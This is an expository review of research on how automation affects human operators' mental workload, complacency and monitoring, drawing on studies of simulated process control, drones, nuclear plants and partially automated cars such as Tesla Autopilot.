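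The experiment had five 40-minute blocks, each with six ordinary faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, one group continued by hand and each of the other groups had an aid. The diagnosis aid identified the fault. The advice aid identified it and listed the steps to handle it. The full aid identified the fault and carried out all the steps once the student approved, an arrangement called management by consent.

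Felt workload fell in every group after the first block, and it fell most with the full aid. Practice explains some of the drop, because workload fell even in the group working by hand. Students with the full aid also got better at logging carbon dioxide as soon as they started using it. Students with the other aids improved more slowly, and those working by hand hardly improved. The researchers scored the logging only while a student was dealing with a fault, so the full aid seems to have freed capacity when students were busiest. The full aid made no significant difference to how fast they clicked on the icon.

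Manzey and colleagues suggest that students using the simpler aids had more to remember, either the steps or how to carry them out. That may be why the benefit appeared in a task that relied on memory but not in one that needed quick reactions. This pattern also fits the theory that people have several pools of mental capacity.

Part of the saving came from checking less. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but students with the full aid ordered a repair after 20.9 seconds on average, against about 28 seconds with the other two. For the most complicated faults, they tended to skip the extra tests needed to confirm the diagnosis. Near the end of the fourth block, the aids gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Between 36 and 50 per cent of students in each aided group accepted it, with no significant difference between the aids. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 identified the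 fault correctly.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so skipped checks don't explain most of those mistakes. The 11 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues think the 11 looked at the numbers without taking them in. If so, they kept checking but with less attention, and checking required some of the capacity that the aid had freed.

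### Eighteen experiments together

Experiments like this one are small and often disagree, so a team that included Wickens and Onnasch combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis published in 2014. Its main finding was that as the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people do worse when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised and defended this finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

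Few of the 18 experiments reported effect sizes, so the team could not average the effects as usual and used ranks instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at zero if the experiment included it. They also ranked the conditions by result, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if the result always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no trend.

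Suppose an experiment compares manual work, an advice aid and full automation. People rate workload significantly lower with either kind of automation than by hand, and the two kinds don't differ significantly. Of the three pairs of conditions, two have lower workload with more automation, none has higher workload, and one is tied. Adjusted for the tie, tau is (0 − 2)/√(3 × 2) = −0.82, where 3 is the number of pairs that differ in automation and 2 is the number that differ in workload.

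This method loses a lot of information. A 5-point drop on the NASA-TLX and a 40-point drop get the same tau if both are significant, and an experiment too small to detect a real drop gets 0. Tau also picks up only steady trends, so if workload were lowest at a moderate degree of automation, tau could be close to 0 even if automation had a large effect. The team averaged the taus across experiments, weighting each equally regardless of size, and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they expected.

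| Measure | Experiments | Rose with more automation | No clear relation | Fell with more automation | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Performance on second tasks | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | +0.29 |
| Felt workload | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |

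People and machines together do the automated task better as the machine does more of it, and this is the best-supported finding. The evidence that automation also frees capacity for other tasks is much weaker. With more automation, workload ratings were lower in half of the experiments that collected them, and performance on second tasks was better in three out of eight experiments.

The average for workload is also less certain than its published p-value suggests. That value is 0.056, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold, but the published test statistic, a t of −1.28 from 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about 0.11. If workload had no relation to automation, about one in nine sets of 12 experiments would give an average at least this far below zero.

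Six of the experiments measured both felt workload and second-task performance, so they test the second premise most directly. More automation affected neither measure in three of them, including Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment with air traffic controllers. In a fourth, workload ratings fell sharply but people did no better on the second task. People both felt less loaded and did better on the second task in only two, the space-capsule experiment and one on military command decisions.

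Automation may free capacity even if performance on a second task doesn't improve. People may already have been doing that task about as well as they could, or they may have used the saved effort to rest. Rest benefits them, but an employer who bought the automation to get more done might not count it as a gain.

The results also depend on what was compared, because the team included experiments that compared two degrees of automation even if nobody worked entirely by hand. The averages are therefore better evidence about whether increasing automation frees additional capacity than about whether introducing it frees any.

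### When more automation felt like more work

Workload ratings rose with automation in two experiments. In one of them, by Endsley and Kaber (1999), people controlled a simulated process that changed as they worked. More automation went with better routine performance (tau of +0.64) and better awareness of the situation (+0.60), but also with higher felt workload (+0.80).

The 2014 team argued that automating a task must reduce its workload almost by definition, since the machine does part of the work. They made an exception for automation that creates new work, such as setup and monitoring, and Endsley and Kaber's experiment may be such a case. If people were following the machine's decisions closely, as supervisors are supposed to, they would have understood more and worked harder. The team also classed this experiment as having a single task, so participants had no other job to which they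 could shift any capacity they saved.

According to Manzey and colleagues, Endsley and Kaber found that people had trouble returning to manual control mainly after using aids that carried out actions for them. The meta-analysis gave the experiment a tau of only 0.025 for performance after a breakdown, because tau can hide trouble that does not grow steadily with the degree of automation.

The 2014 team looked for a threshold in six experiments that compared aids that only gathered or analysed information with aids that also recommended or chose actions. In this subset, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. The team concluded that people should stay involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, both from Manzey's group in Berlin, so very little data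 supports the threshold.

### Automating the part that is overloaded

If people have several separate pools of mental capacity, automation should help most when it relieves the pool that is running short. Researchers in Florida tested this by having 60 undergraduates operate a simulated robot vehicle in a town. The students steered it along a set route with a joystick, watched its video feed for enemy soldiers and armed civilians, and watched a map for icons that appeared, disappeared or moved. Steering was easy, but both watching tasks relied on close visual attention.

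Thirty-one of the students heard a sound whenever the map changed, though it didn't indicate what had changed. The other 29 had a self-driving vehicle, which relieved them of a whole task. If automation freed capacity in proportion to the work it took over, the self-driving vehicle should have helped more than the sound.

The self-driving vehicle helped students identify map changes much less than the sound did. Students with the sound correctly identified 64 per cent of the changes when it was on and 44 per cent when it was off. Students with the self-driving vehicle identified 48 per cent when it drove itself and 44 per cent when they drove.

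The sound improved the task it was designed to help, so its success doesn't show that it freed capacity for other tasks. Neither kind of automation helped students spot significantly more enemies on the video feed. They did slightly better in runs where the automation switched on and off (75 per cent) than in runs where it stayed on (71 per cent).

Students with the more useful aid, the sound, also reported a higher workload. They rated their time pressure at 65 on the NASA-TLX and their effort at 74, compared with 51 and 62 for students with the self-driving vehicle. The sound group's heartbeats were also more even, which usually indicates more load. The researchers think the sound made students notice changes they would otherwise have missed without realizing it, so they tried harder. Yeh and Wickens had predicted this pattern, in which extra effort improves performance and raises workload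 ratings. Every student had one of the two aids, so the ratings can't show whether either aid lowered workload compared with having none.

In some runs, the automation came on three minutes after the map got busy and went off three minutes after it calmed down. Heartbeat measurements suggested that, compared with leaving the automation on throughout, this lowered the load for students with the sound but raised it for students with the self-driving vehicle. Switching the steering between person and machine did nothing to help with the map and may have been another thing to keep track of. Turning automation on in response to busy periods helped here only if it relieved the part of the job that had become busier.

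Automating more of a task doesn't always free more capacity for the others. In a simulated flight described in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), people tracked more accurately with either of two levels of automated targeting than by hand. But they responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer only found and identified the target and they released the weapon themselves than when the targeting was fully automated.

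### Four drones for two hours

In most of these experiments the aid was usually right. Automation that is often wrong might use more capacity than it frees, and operators might feel the loss more as a long shift goes on. Another Florida experiment tested both possibilities with 131 psychology students, who supervised four simulated drones for two hours without a break.

The drones followed their routes automatically and sent back pictures, which arrived in two queues. In one queue, the student counted the green diamonds among other shapes. In the other, the student checked whether the computer had marked the right tanks for attack. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly in shape. The computer recommended an answer for each picture, and the student had 20 or 30 seconds to accept or change it. Students also had to click on unidentified aircraft, respond to warning lights, listen for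 their call sign and answer chat messages. The researchers kept the pace slow, at about two tasks a minute, to see how people cope with a long, undemanding shift.

The computer's recommendations were right 86.7 per cent of the time for 67 students and 60 per cent of the time for the other 64. The researchers chose these figures because Wickens and Dixon, comparing 20 earlier studies, had estimated that an aid is worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70 per cent of the time.

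At the end of the session, students with the less reliable automation gave an average NASA-TLX workload score of 39.7, against 32.3 for the others. Both groups had the same jobs and saw the same number of pictures, so the extra load came from dealing with more wrong answers. The students with less reliable automation also became more worried during the session, while the others did not. The 7-point difference is modest, a little under half a standard deviation, but it shows that the workload of supervising automation depends on how accurate the automation is, even when it does the same amount of work.

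Both scores are well below the middle of the scale and far below those in Grier and colleagues' factory-inspection task. The drone supervisors did not become significantly more distressed, although distress is typical of laboratory vigilance tasks. So a person can supervise several automated tasks for two hours and rate the workload as fairly low.

However, the students' engagement (their energy, motivation and concentration) fell by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. Accuracy on the tank pictures also declined, but much later than in a typical vigilance task. With the less reliable automation, accuracy held roughly steady for the first 45 minutes, fell over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. Students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, which may have prompted a final effort. They let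 more pictures expire unopened after the first 45 minutes, whichever version of the automation they had.

The researchers expected tired students to save effort by accepting more of the computer's recommendations. On the tank pictures, students instead accepted fewer as time went on, particularly when the automation was less reliable. One explanation the researchers offer is that students came to treat judging the computer's advice as an extra task and, when tired, dropped it by ignoring the advice. That would be a poor way to save effort, since the computer was right almost nine times out of ten. It would also mean that using even a good aid takes capacity.

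The experiment had no group that worked without automation, so it can't show whether either version saved effort compared with doing everything by hand. The students also rated their workload only once, after two hours, so the ratings don't show whether the load changed during that time.

### Does any of this apply to real workplaces?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students with a few hours of training. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that designers of nuclear plants and cockpits can't rely on it. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and one of those used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at these four separately and found mostly zero effects. In one of them, routine performance fell with more automation. They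 did not think more detailed models would help, and suspected that the concept of levels of automation itself was at fault.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the lumberjack effect themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed nuclear operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full plant simulator, with four degrees of automation from manual upwards. Workload did not fall as automation increased, and the crews did not handle failures any worse. Their situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicted.

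Wickens and colleagues replied with five criticisms:

- The automation never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant, and the automation was there to help the crew deal with it, so more automation might well have improved the crews' response.
- The awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
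- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
- With eight crews in each of the groups that met the conditions in a different order, the experiment may have been too small to detect real differences.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

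Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces is still an open question. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), they answered their critics point by point and kept to that conclusion.

Wickens and colleagues make a good case that the experiment was a weak test of what happens when automation fails, but of their criticisms, only the one about sample size bears directly on workload. The finding that more automation did not relieve the crews therefore deserves some weight, though a small experiment can easily miss a moderate effect. There is little evidence from professionals on either side. Of the four experiments in the meta-analysis that tested people other than students, only Metzger and Parasuraman's collected workload ratings, and it also found no relation between automation and workload.

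Later work in nuclear control rooms has not settled the question. Researchers in Hunan compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures. With more automation, operators performed better and had lower mental workload but were less aware of the situation, much as the lumberjack effect predicts.

Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, had students follow an emergency procedure under management by consent, where they approved each step, and under management by exception, where they did not have to. Average NASA-TLX scores were low and did not differ significantly, at 22.2 for consent and 25.4 for exception. Under management by exception, the students responded faster on a second task (10.1 seconds against 12.5) but felt more time pressure (28 against 19). They seem to have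 had more spare capacity when they did not have to approve each step, and the added time pressure may have arisen because the procedure moved on without their approval.

In an earlier experiment with a similar procedure and no automation, students gave an average workload score of 30.9. Workload was lower with automation, but that could be because those participants worked alone, while the earlier students worked in crews of three, which adds talking and coordination.

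Researchers disagree about whether students can stand in for operators. Lin, Matthews and colleagues argued in *Novices as models of expert operators* that they can, at least for identifying safety concerns related to workload in nuclear plants. That would answer part of Jamieson and Skraaning's objection. The other part is that an experiment that automates one clearly defined task leaves out how the many automated systems in a real plant affect one another.

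Professionals may also adjust how much they take on, as air traffic controllers do when traffic builds up. If automation relieves them, they may return to a job they had been neglecting, which would leave their workload ratings unchanged. An unchanged rating could therefore mean that the automation freed no capacity or that the crew used the freed capacity at once. To tell which, researchers would have to record what the crew did with its time as well as how loaded it felt.

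## When a low workload rating means the monitoring is not being done

A workload rating that falls after automation is as hard to interpret as one that stays the same, because the operator may have stopped doing part of the job. In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. They skipped the taxi checklist that would have had them confirm the setting, and the take-off warning system failed to alert them. In a NASA report, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) blames the accident partly on the crew's reliance on automation. A crew that skips a checklist has less to do and would presumably give the taxi a lower workload rating.

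A job requires enough monitoring to notice faults in time, but a person may do much less. The required monitoring is part of the task demand, but people can rate only the work they actually did.

Incomplete monitoring makes automation seem to free more capacity than it does. Suppose that doing a task by hand takes 60 per cent of someone's capacity and proper supervision of the machine would take 45 per cent. The real saving is 15 percentage points. If the person spends only 20 per cent on supervision, the saving looks like 40 points, but 25 of those come from skipped monitoring.

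### Three explanations for a low rating

A low workload rating may mean that the machine has reduced what the job requires, as when a recorded voice that was always right told people when to look for an aircraft. It may also mean that the person is making less effort and monitoring less than the job requires. Or the person may be doing all the monitoring without feeling how much effort it takes. White and colleagues suggested this about students who reacted more slowly when they used a chatbot but whose workload ratings hardly changed.

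Other measures can help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation for the low rating | Failures caught | Looks at the automated task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job requires less | Most | Fewer, but enough | Better |
| The person withdrew effort | Fewer | Too few, or enough but with little taken in | Better or unchanged |
| The person doesn't feel the demand | Most | Enough | Worse than the rating suggests |

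Second-task performance can't show that someone has withdrawn effort, because a person who neglects the monitoring may do the second task very well. Eye movements can mislead too, since Willems and Truitt's controllers kept looking at the traffic but took in less of it. Missed failures are the most direct evidence, provided no alarm announces them. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays and overlooked the machine's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention to itself, but only someone who is already looking will notice a fault the machine missed.

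### The complacency experiment

The best-known evidence that people stop monitoring comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two experiments with 40 people in all. Accident investigators had long used "complacency" to describe pilots who trusted their equipment too much, but nobody had shown its effect on performance under controlled conditions. An earlier report on the research, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the set-up with 24 adults.

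Each person did three tasks at once on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The third task, which the computer mostly handled, was to watch four gauges for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved and press the right key.

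The computer always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) for some people and 9 (56.25 per cent) for others. For the rest, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Everyone did four 30-minute sessions, and for the last 20 minutes the computer caught no malfunctions.

People whose computer varied in reliability soon caught more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while those whose computer had constant reliability caught far fewer. The difference was not significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every ten-minute block after that. Both groups had caught most faults when they did the job by hand, so they were capable of it. When the computer stopped working, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

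Surprisingly, the constant group was no better at detecting faults with a computer that missed seven every ten minutes than with one that missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form an early impression of a machine and don't revise it if the machine keeps behaving the same way. With only 24 people spread over four schedules (two constant and two alternating from different starting points), the experiment could easily have missed an effect of reliability. But the 2019 experiment had four times as many people and displays that were right 70, 85 or 95 per cent of the time, and detection was again much the same at every level.

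The group that neglected the gauges did not steer or manage fuel any better, even if monitoring less saved them effort. An experimenter who measured only those tasks would have missed the neglect.

In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people then caught the computer's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varied. This fits an earlier study described by Prinzel, in which people only watched simulated air traffic, helped by an aid that failed twice in two hours. They responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. People seem to neglect a machine because other tasks compete for their attention. This is a problem for the usual case for automation, since people automate a task mainly to get on with others.

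People can also neglect monitoring while doing better on their other tasks. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, the computer took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time, and people were asked to note any odd behaviour by the software. They tracked more accurately while it handled the gauges or the fuel, though the benefits of automation generally shrank with practice. But they noted only 50 per cent of the oddities when the software did the tracking, 40 per cent when it monitored the gauges and 25 per cent when it managed the fuel. The researchers had deliberately avoided encouraging people to hunt for oddities, so these figures reflect how little people may supervise while their other work improves, rather than how well they can supervise.

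### Lower ratings alongside missed failures

Prinzel's own experiment used the same three tasks and added the NASA-TLX. Thirty people, most of them student pilots, first rated how confident they were that they would do well on a monitoring task. Prinzel divided them into a more confident half and a less confident half, which had performed equally well on an ordinary vigilance task.

The less confident half rated their workload lower, at 58.0 compared with 62.7, and were worse at catching the failures. Prinzel scored detection by averaging the share of failures caught with the share of false alarms avoided, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The less confident half scored 0.74 and the others 0.89. If nobody had raised any false alarms, those scores would mean catching 48 and 78 per cent of the failures. The worst results came from less confident people whose computer had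 constant reliability.

Choosing between the two ways of working by their workload ratings would have favoured the one in which people missed more failures. But the lower ratings were partly accurate. People could hand the tracking to the computer when the tasks got harder, and 87 per cent of the less confident half did so, compared with none of the others. The less confident half even rated the hard condition as less work than the easy one. Prinzel writes that they also monitored better than the confident half in the hard condition, but gives no separate detection scores for the two conditions. The lower average therefore probably reflects both real relief from tracking and neglected monitoring, and the NASA-TLX score doesn't show how much each contributed.

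### Is it wrong to look rarely?

Calling these people complacent assumes that they should have looked more often. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this assumption in 2000. If a machine rarely fails, a sensible operator with other things to do will rarely look at it, and so will sometimes miss a failure. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. A researcher would have to show that the operator looked less often than an ideal operator would. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

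The experiment's instructions give this objection some support. Parasuraman and colleagues told people to focus on the tracking and fuel because the computer would watch the gauges. They then told people that they still had to supervise the computer, but didn't say how often to look at the gauges.

The value of a look also depends on how often the machine fails. Each fault lasted ten seconds, so a person had to look about every ten seconds, or 60 times in a ten-minute block, to be sure of catching them all. That is about nine looks for each fault caught with the computer that missed seven faults, and 30 with the better computer. If people catch 80 per cent of the faults left by the worse computer and only 30 per cent of those left by the better one, the worse computer and its supervisor deal with 9 + 5.6 = 14.6 of the 16 faults. The better computer and its supervisor also deal with 14 + 0.6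 = 14.6, with much less watching.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard. It assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks and calculated which had the lowest. The best division was the same however reliable the automation was, which makes sense if the aim is to catch every fault, since each fault is visible for ten seconds whether there are two or seven. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that had a higher penalty than the model's recommendation. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency ought to make it worse.

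Parasuraman and Manzey accepted much of the objection in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They kept the word "complacency" but required evidence that the person monitored less than some standard and that the system performed worse as a result. They also explained complacency by how people divide their attention among competing tasks, which makes it less of a character flaw. The review concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. If so, telling operators to be less complacent is unlikely to help much. In a study Prinzel cites, moving the automated gauges to the middle of the screen did not help either, so the problem can't just be that people had too far to look.

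The dispute over whether looking rarely is sensible or careless matters more for blame than for workload. Either way, people who look rarely are monitoring less, and their ratings will be lower. How much monitoring the job requires depends on the consequences of a missed fault, which often fall on someone other than the operator. If an employer decides that catching 14.6 faults out of 16 is good enough, an operator who looks rarely has met the requirement, and the reduction in workload is real. But if one missed fault could destroy the plant, the same operator has saved effort by skipping the monitoring that justified having a person there.

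### Why people monitor less than the job requires

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* observes that researchers understand when complacency occurs better than why it occurs. Three theories propose explanations, and each affects how to interpret a workload score.

Robert Hockey, a British psychologist who studied performance under stress, proposed that people regulate their effort. When a job gets harder or they get tired, they can try harder to keep up their standards, which causes strain, or they can lower their standards. They usually protect the task they consider most important and cut back on the rest. In an experiment by Hockey, Wastell and Sauer, trained people who had gone a night without sleep ran a simulated life-support system about as well as usual but did worse on the secondary tasks. The complacency experiment seems to show a similar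 pattern, since people kept up the two tasks they had been told to focus on and neglected the gauges, then monitored them better once the computer had plainly stopped working.

If Hockey is right, a workload rating reflects the effort an operator chose to make and the standard they chose to meet. Two operators can rate the same job 30 and 50 because only the second is doing it properly. So a fall in the average rating after automation could mean that operators have lowered their standards.

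The second theory is that people's attentional capacity shrinks when a job demands less of them. Young and Stanton argue for it in *Attention and automation* and call it malleable attentional resources theory. Suppose a driver has 100 units of capacity, and automation cuts what the job needs from 60 units to 30. If capacity stays at 100, spare capacity rises from 40 to 70. If capacity shrinks to 70, spare capacity is still 40, although the job now uses a smaller share of the driver's capacity. If the automation then fails and the job suddenly needs 80 units, the driver with 70 is 10 short.

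Young and Stanton's evidence comes from a driving simulator in which the car controlled its speed, its steering, both or neither. Drivers also compared pairs of shapes whenever they had attention to spare. They gave fewer correct answers per second spent looking at the shapes as the car did more of the driving, which Young and Stanton took as a sign of shrinking capacity. But drivers with little else to do may have looked at the shapes without hurrying, which would lower the rate even if their capacity had not changed.

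The theory also fits the complacency experiment poorly. People who only watched the gauges had the least to do, so their capacity should have shrunk the most, yet they caught failures very efficiently. Shrinking capacity may still matter on long, quiet drives. If it does, a low workload rating there would be a sign that the driver may cope badly with an emergency.

Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock distinguished two kinds of fatigue. Active fatigue comes from constantly making adjustments, such as steering through gusts of wind. Passive fatigue comes from monitoring with hardly anything to do. Saxby and colleagues designed their simulated drives to produce both kinds, and the students who watched the car drive itself rated their workload lowest even though they had disengaged the most. Grier and colleagues cite earlier vigilance studies in which people grew more tired, sleepy and restless,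 and got more headaches, as a watch went on.

A workload questionnaire has no item for sleepiness, so someone who is nearly asleep can truthfully report that the job demanded little and took little effort. Interpreting a low score therefore requires a separate question about sleepiness, asked late in the shift.

A drop in workload counts only if the person still did the monitoring the job requires, and this rule holds even if none of the three theories is true of every operator. A company testing a new system can plant some silent failures, decide beforehand how many of them operators must catch, and compare workload ratings only if operators catch that many. Without such a test, automation will also seem to reduce the workload of drivers who look away from the road and office workers who approve AI output without reading it.

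## Drivers with adaptive cruise control and partial automation

Carmakers sell systems that automate different amounts of the driving, so researchers can compare how much each one reduces the driver's workload. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts the systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 0, the driver does everything. Adaptive cruise control (Level 1) keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. Partial driving automation (Level 2), such as Tesla's Autopilot, also steers, but the driver must constantly watch the road and the system, notice anything the car has missed, and take over when necessary. At Level 3, the driver can do something else until the car reaches its limits and signals the driver to take over. Level 4 cars, such as robotaxis, need no driver within a limited area, and Level 5 cars would need none anywhere.

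At Level 2, the car does most of the steering and speed control but the driver still does all the monitoring, so it is the best test of whether monitoring takes less effort than driving. A lower workload at Level 3 would not show this, because the car also does much of the monitoring.

### Early results, mostly from simulators

Workload ratings collected by 2014 suggested that automation made driving much less demanding. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) combined 32 studies in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*. Felt workload averaged 43.5 out of 100 when people drove by hand, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, and 22.7 with what the team called highly automated driving. Adaptive cruise control lowered the ratings in 22 of the 24 studies that compared it with manual driving, and highly automated driving lowered them in all 15.

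Adaptive cruise control reduces workload only slightly because drivers still steer by hand. They have to look at the road and correct the wheel at least every three seconds, so they have little chance to do anything else. Even this small saving can come partly from watching less closely. In a test-track study in the review, Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) found that drivers with adaptive cruise control rated their workload at 29, against 34 by hand, and did about an eighth more of a side task on a screen. They also took 2.7 seconds to react to the brake lights of the car ahead, compared with 2.0 seconds by hand.

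The figure for highly automated driving is only a rough guide to Level 2, because De Winter and colleagues counted any car that controlled both its speed and its steering, and many of the drivers were free to stop watching the road. In one simulator study, people played DVDs for 32.5 per cent of the time in the automated car and 2.6 per cent when they drove by hand. On a test track, eight of 30 drivers fell asleep, although the researchers had told them that the steering might fail. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, later picked out six conditions in the review that matched Level 2. Workload fell by 13.5 points in those conditions, compared with about 21 for the whole group.

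Much of the average also comes from Young and Stanton, who ran six of the 15 comparisons between manual and highly automated driving. Their drivers used a simulator and compared shapes as a side task. According to the scores that de Winter and colleagues list, average workload fell from 61 to 15 in those six experiments and from 38 to 28 in the other nine.

De Winter and colleagues also compared how much drivers got done on a display inside the car. Drivers completed 12 per cent more items with adaptive cruise control than when driving by hand, and more than two and a half times as many with highly automated driving as by hand. But when the side task did not need the eyes, such as remembering words heard over a hands-free phone, automation made no significant difference. Few studies used tasks of that kind, so a small benefit may have been missed. Still, the results suggest that automation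 mainly freed the drivers' eyes and hands. A Level 2 driver has to keep watching the road, and so can't properly look at anything else.

### Sixteen drivers on Dutch motorways

Stapel and colleagues wanted to know whether automation lowers workload on real roads when drivers do keep watching. The simulator studies suggested that it would. But experienced drivers stay in lane and keep their distance almost without thinking. According to one theory, such skills use hardly any mental capacity, so handing them to a car should free very little.

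In March 2017, the team put 16 people in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot. Eight were Tesla owners with long experience of the system, seven of whom used it every day. The other eight had never used driving automation, not even adaptive cruise control. Everyone drove on the eastern part of the Amsterdam ring road, which has heavy traffic and many slip roads, and on a straight, quiet motorway between Almere and Lelystad, where drivers usually ended up behind a lorry. On each road they spent about ten minutes driving by hand and ten with Autopilot, in random order. During the second half of each drive they did the DRT, with a tone as the signal, and then rated their workload on the unweighted NASA-TLX.

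| Drivers and road | Felt workload, by hand | Felt workload, Autopilot | DRT response, by hand | DRT response, Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, busy road | 48.3 | 24.3 | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Newcomers, busy road | 42.6 | 42.9 | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| Owners, quiet road | 32.0 | 10.2 | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| Newcomers, quiet road | 29.6 | 24.7 | 420 ms | 451 ms |

Averaged over both roads, the owners rated their workload 22.9 points lower with Autopilot. The newcomers rated it 2.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But drivers responded to the tone 38 milliseconds slower overall with Autopilot, which suggests that they had less spare capacity. The owners did no better on this test than the newcomers. Autopilot slowed responses by 64 milliseconds in busy traffic and by 13 milliseconds on the quiet road, though the difference between the roads was not quite statistically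 significant (p = 0.065).

These delays are short, but driving itself does not slow responses by much. Stapel and colleagues cite a figure from the DRT standard that ordinary driving adds 52 milliseconds to the response time of someone doing only the DRT. In busy traffic, supervising Autopilot added about the same delay again compared with driving by hand. Talking added much more, at 240 milliseconds.

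The owners' results show most clearly that felt workload can fall without spare capacity rising. With Autopilot on the ring road, their workload ratings halved, but their responses slowed by 57 milliseconds. Busy hands can't explain the slower responses, because they would slow people driving manually, not people using Autopilot. On the quiet road, the owners' ratings fell by two thirds and their response times barely changed. They may have been right that Autopilot was easy there, although only six owners gave usable DRT data.

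Stapel and colleagues offer two explanations. Supervising the car may take more capacity than driving it, without experienced users noticing. Or the automation may free some capacity, but drivers who are told to watch carefully may use even more than that to monitor it. In either case, drivers would overestimate how much capacity they have left for a phone call or a touchscreen.

Loyalty to the car could also explain the owners' low ratings, since they came from a Tesla forum and people who like their car may score it well on any questionnaire. One of the owners was also the project's safety instructor and had already sat beside eight other drivers during the experiment. Loyalty would not explain why the owners responded more slowly.

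The researchers asked the drivers to stay attentive, and the instructor and an experimenter rode along. The results are therefore a fair guide to the workload of supervising the automation as the manufacturer intends, but less so to what people do when they drive alone. The eye tracker failed early in the study, so the researchers have no record of how well the drivers watched the road.

### Other studies with real cars

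In a British study, *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving* (Kim, Revell and colleagues, 2023), eight drivers tried three Level 2 cars on motorways and in towns. They rated their workload higher with the automation than when they drove manually, and the less experienced drivers reported more workload than the experienced ones. The sample was very small, and all eight belonged to the project team. Towns, with their junctions, parked cars and pedestrians, also give a Level 2 driver much more to supervise than motorways do.

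American researchers tested many more drivers and mostly found no difference. McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues (2023), in *This is your brain on autopilot*, recorded EEG from 71 people who drove four Level 2 cars on two interstates near Salt Lake City. The brain rhythms associated with mental workload and visual engagement were the same with and without automation. Lohani and colleagues (2021), also with 71 drivers, found no difference in heart rate, heart rate variability or DRT responses. Both samples had 39 drivers aged 21 to 40 and 32 aged 41 to 64, so they were probably the same people, and the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. In a smaller pilot study, *Driver arousal and workload under partial vehicle automation* (2020), 28 drivers showed no difference on five such measures. The researchers also compared how well "no difference" and "some difference" explained the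 data, and the result strongly favoured no difference. This is better evidence than a test that merely failed to find an effect.

In a later American study, McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024) tested 30 people on two interstates, one straighter and one more mountainous, before and after six weeks of daily driving with a Level 2 car. Responses on the DRT were slower with the automation on, as in the Dutch study, but the EEG again showed no difference. The EEG may not be sensitive enough to detect a small change in load, or something else may have slowed the responses.

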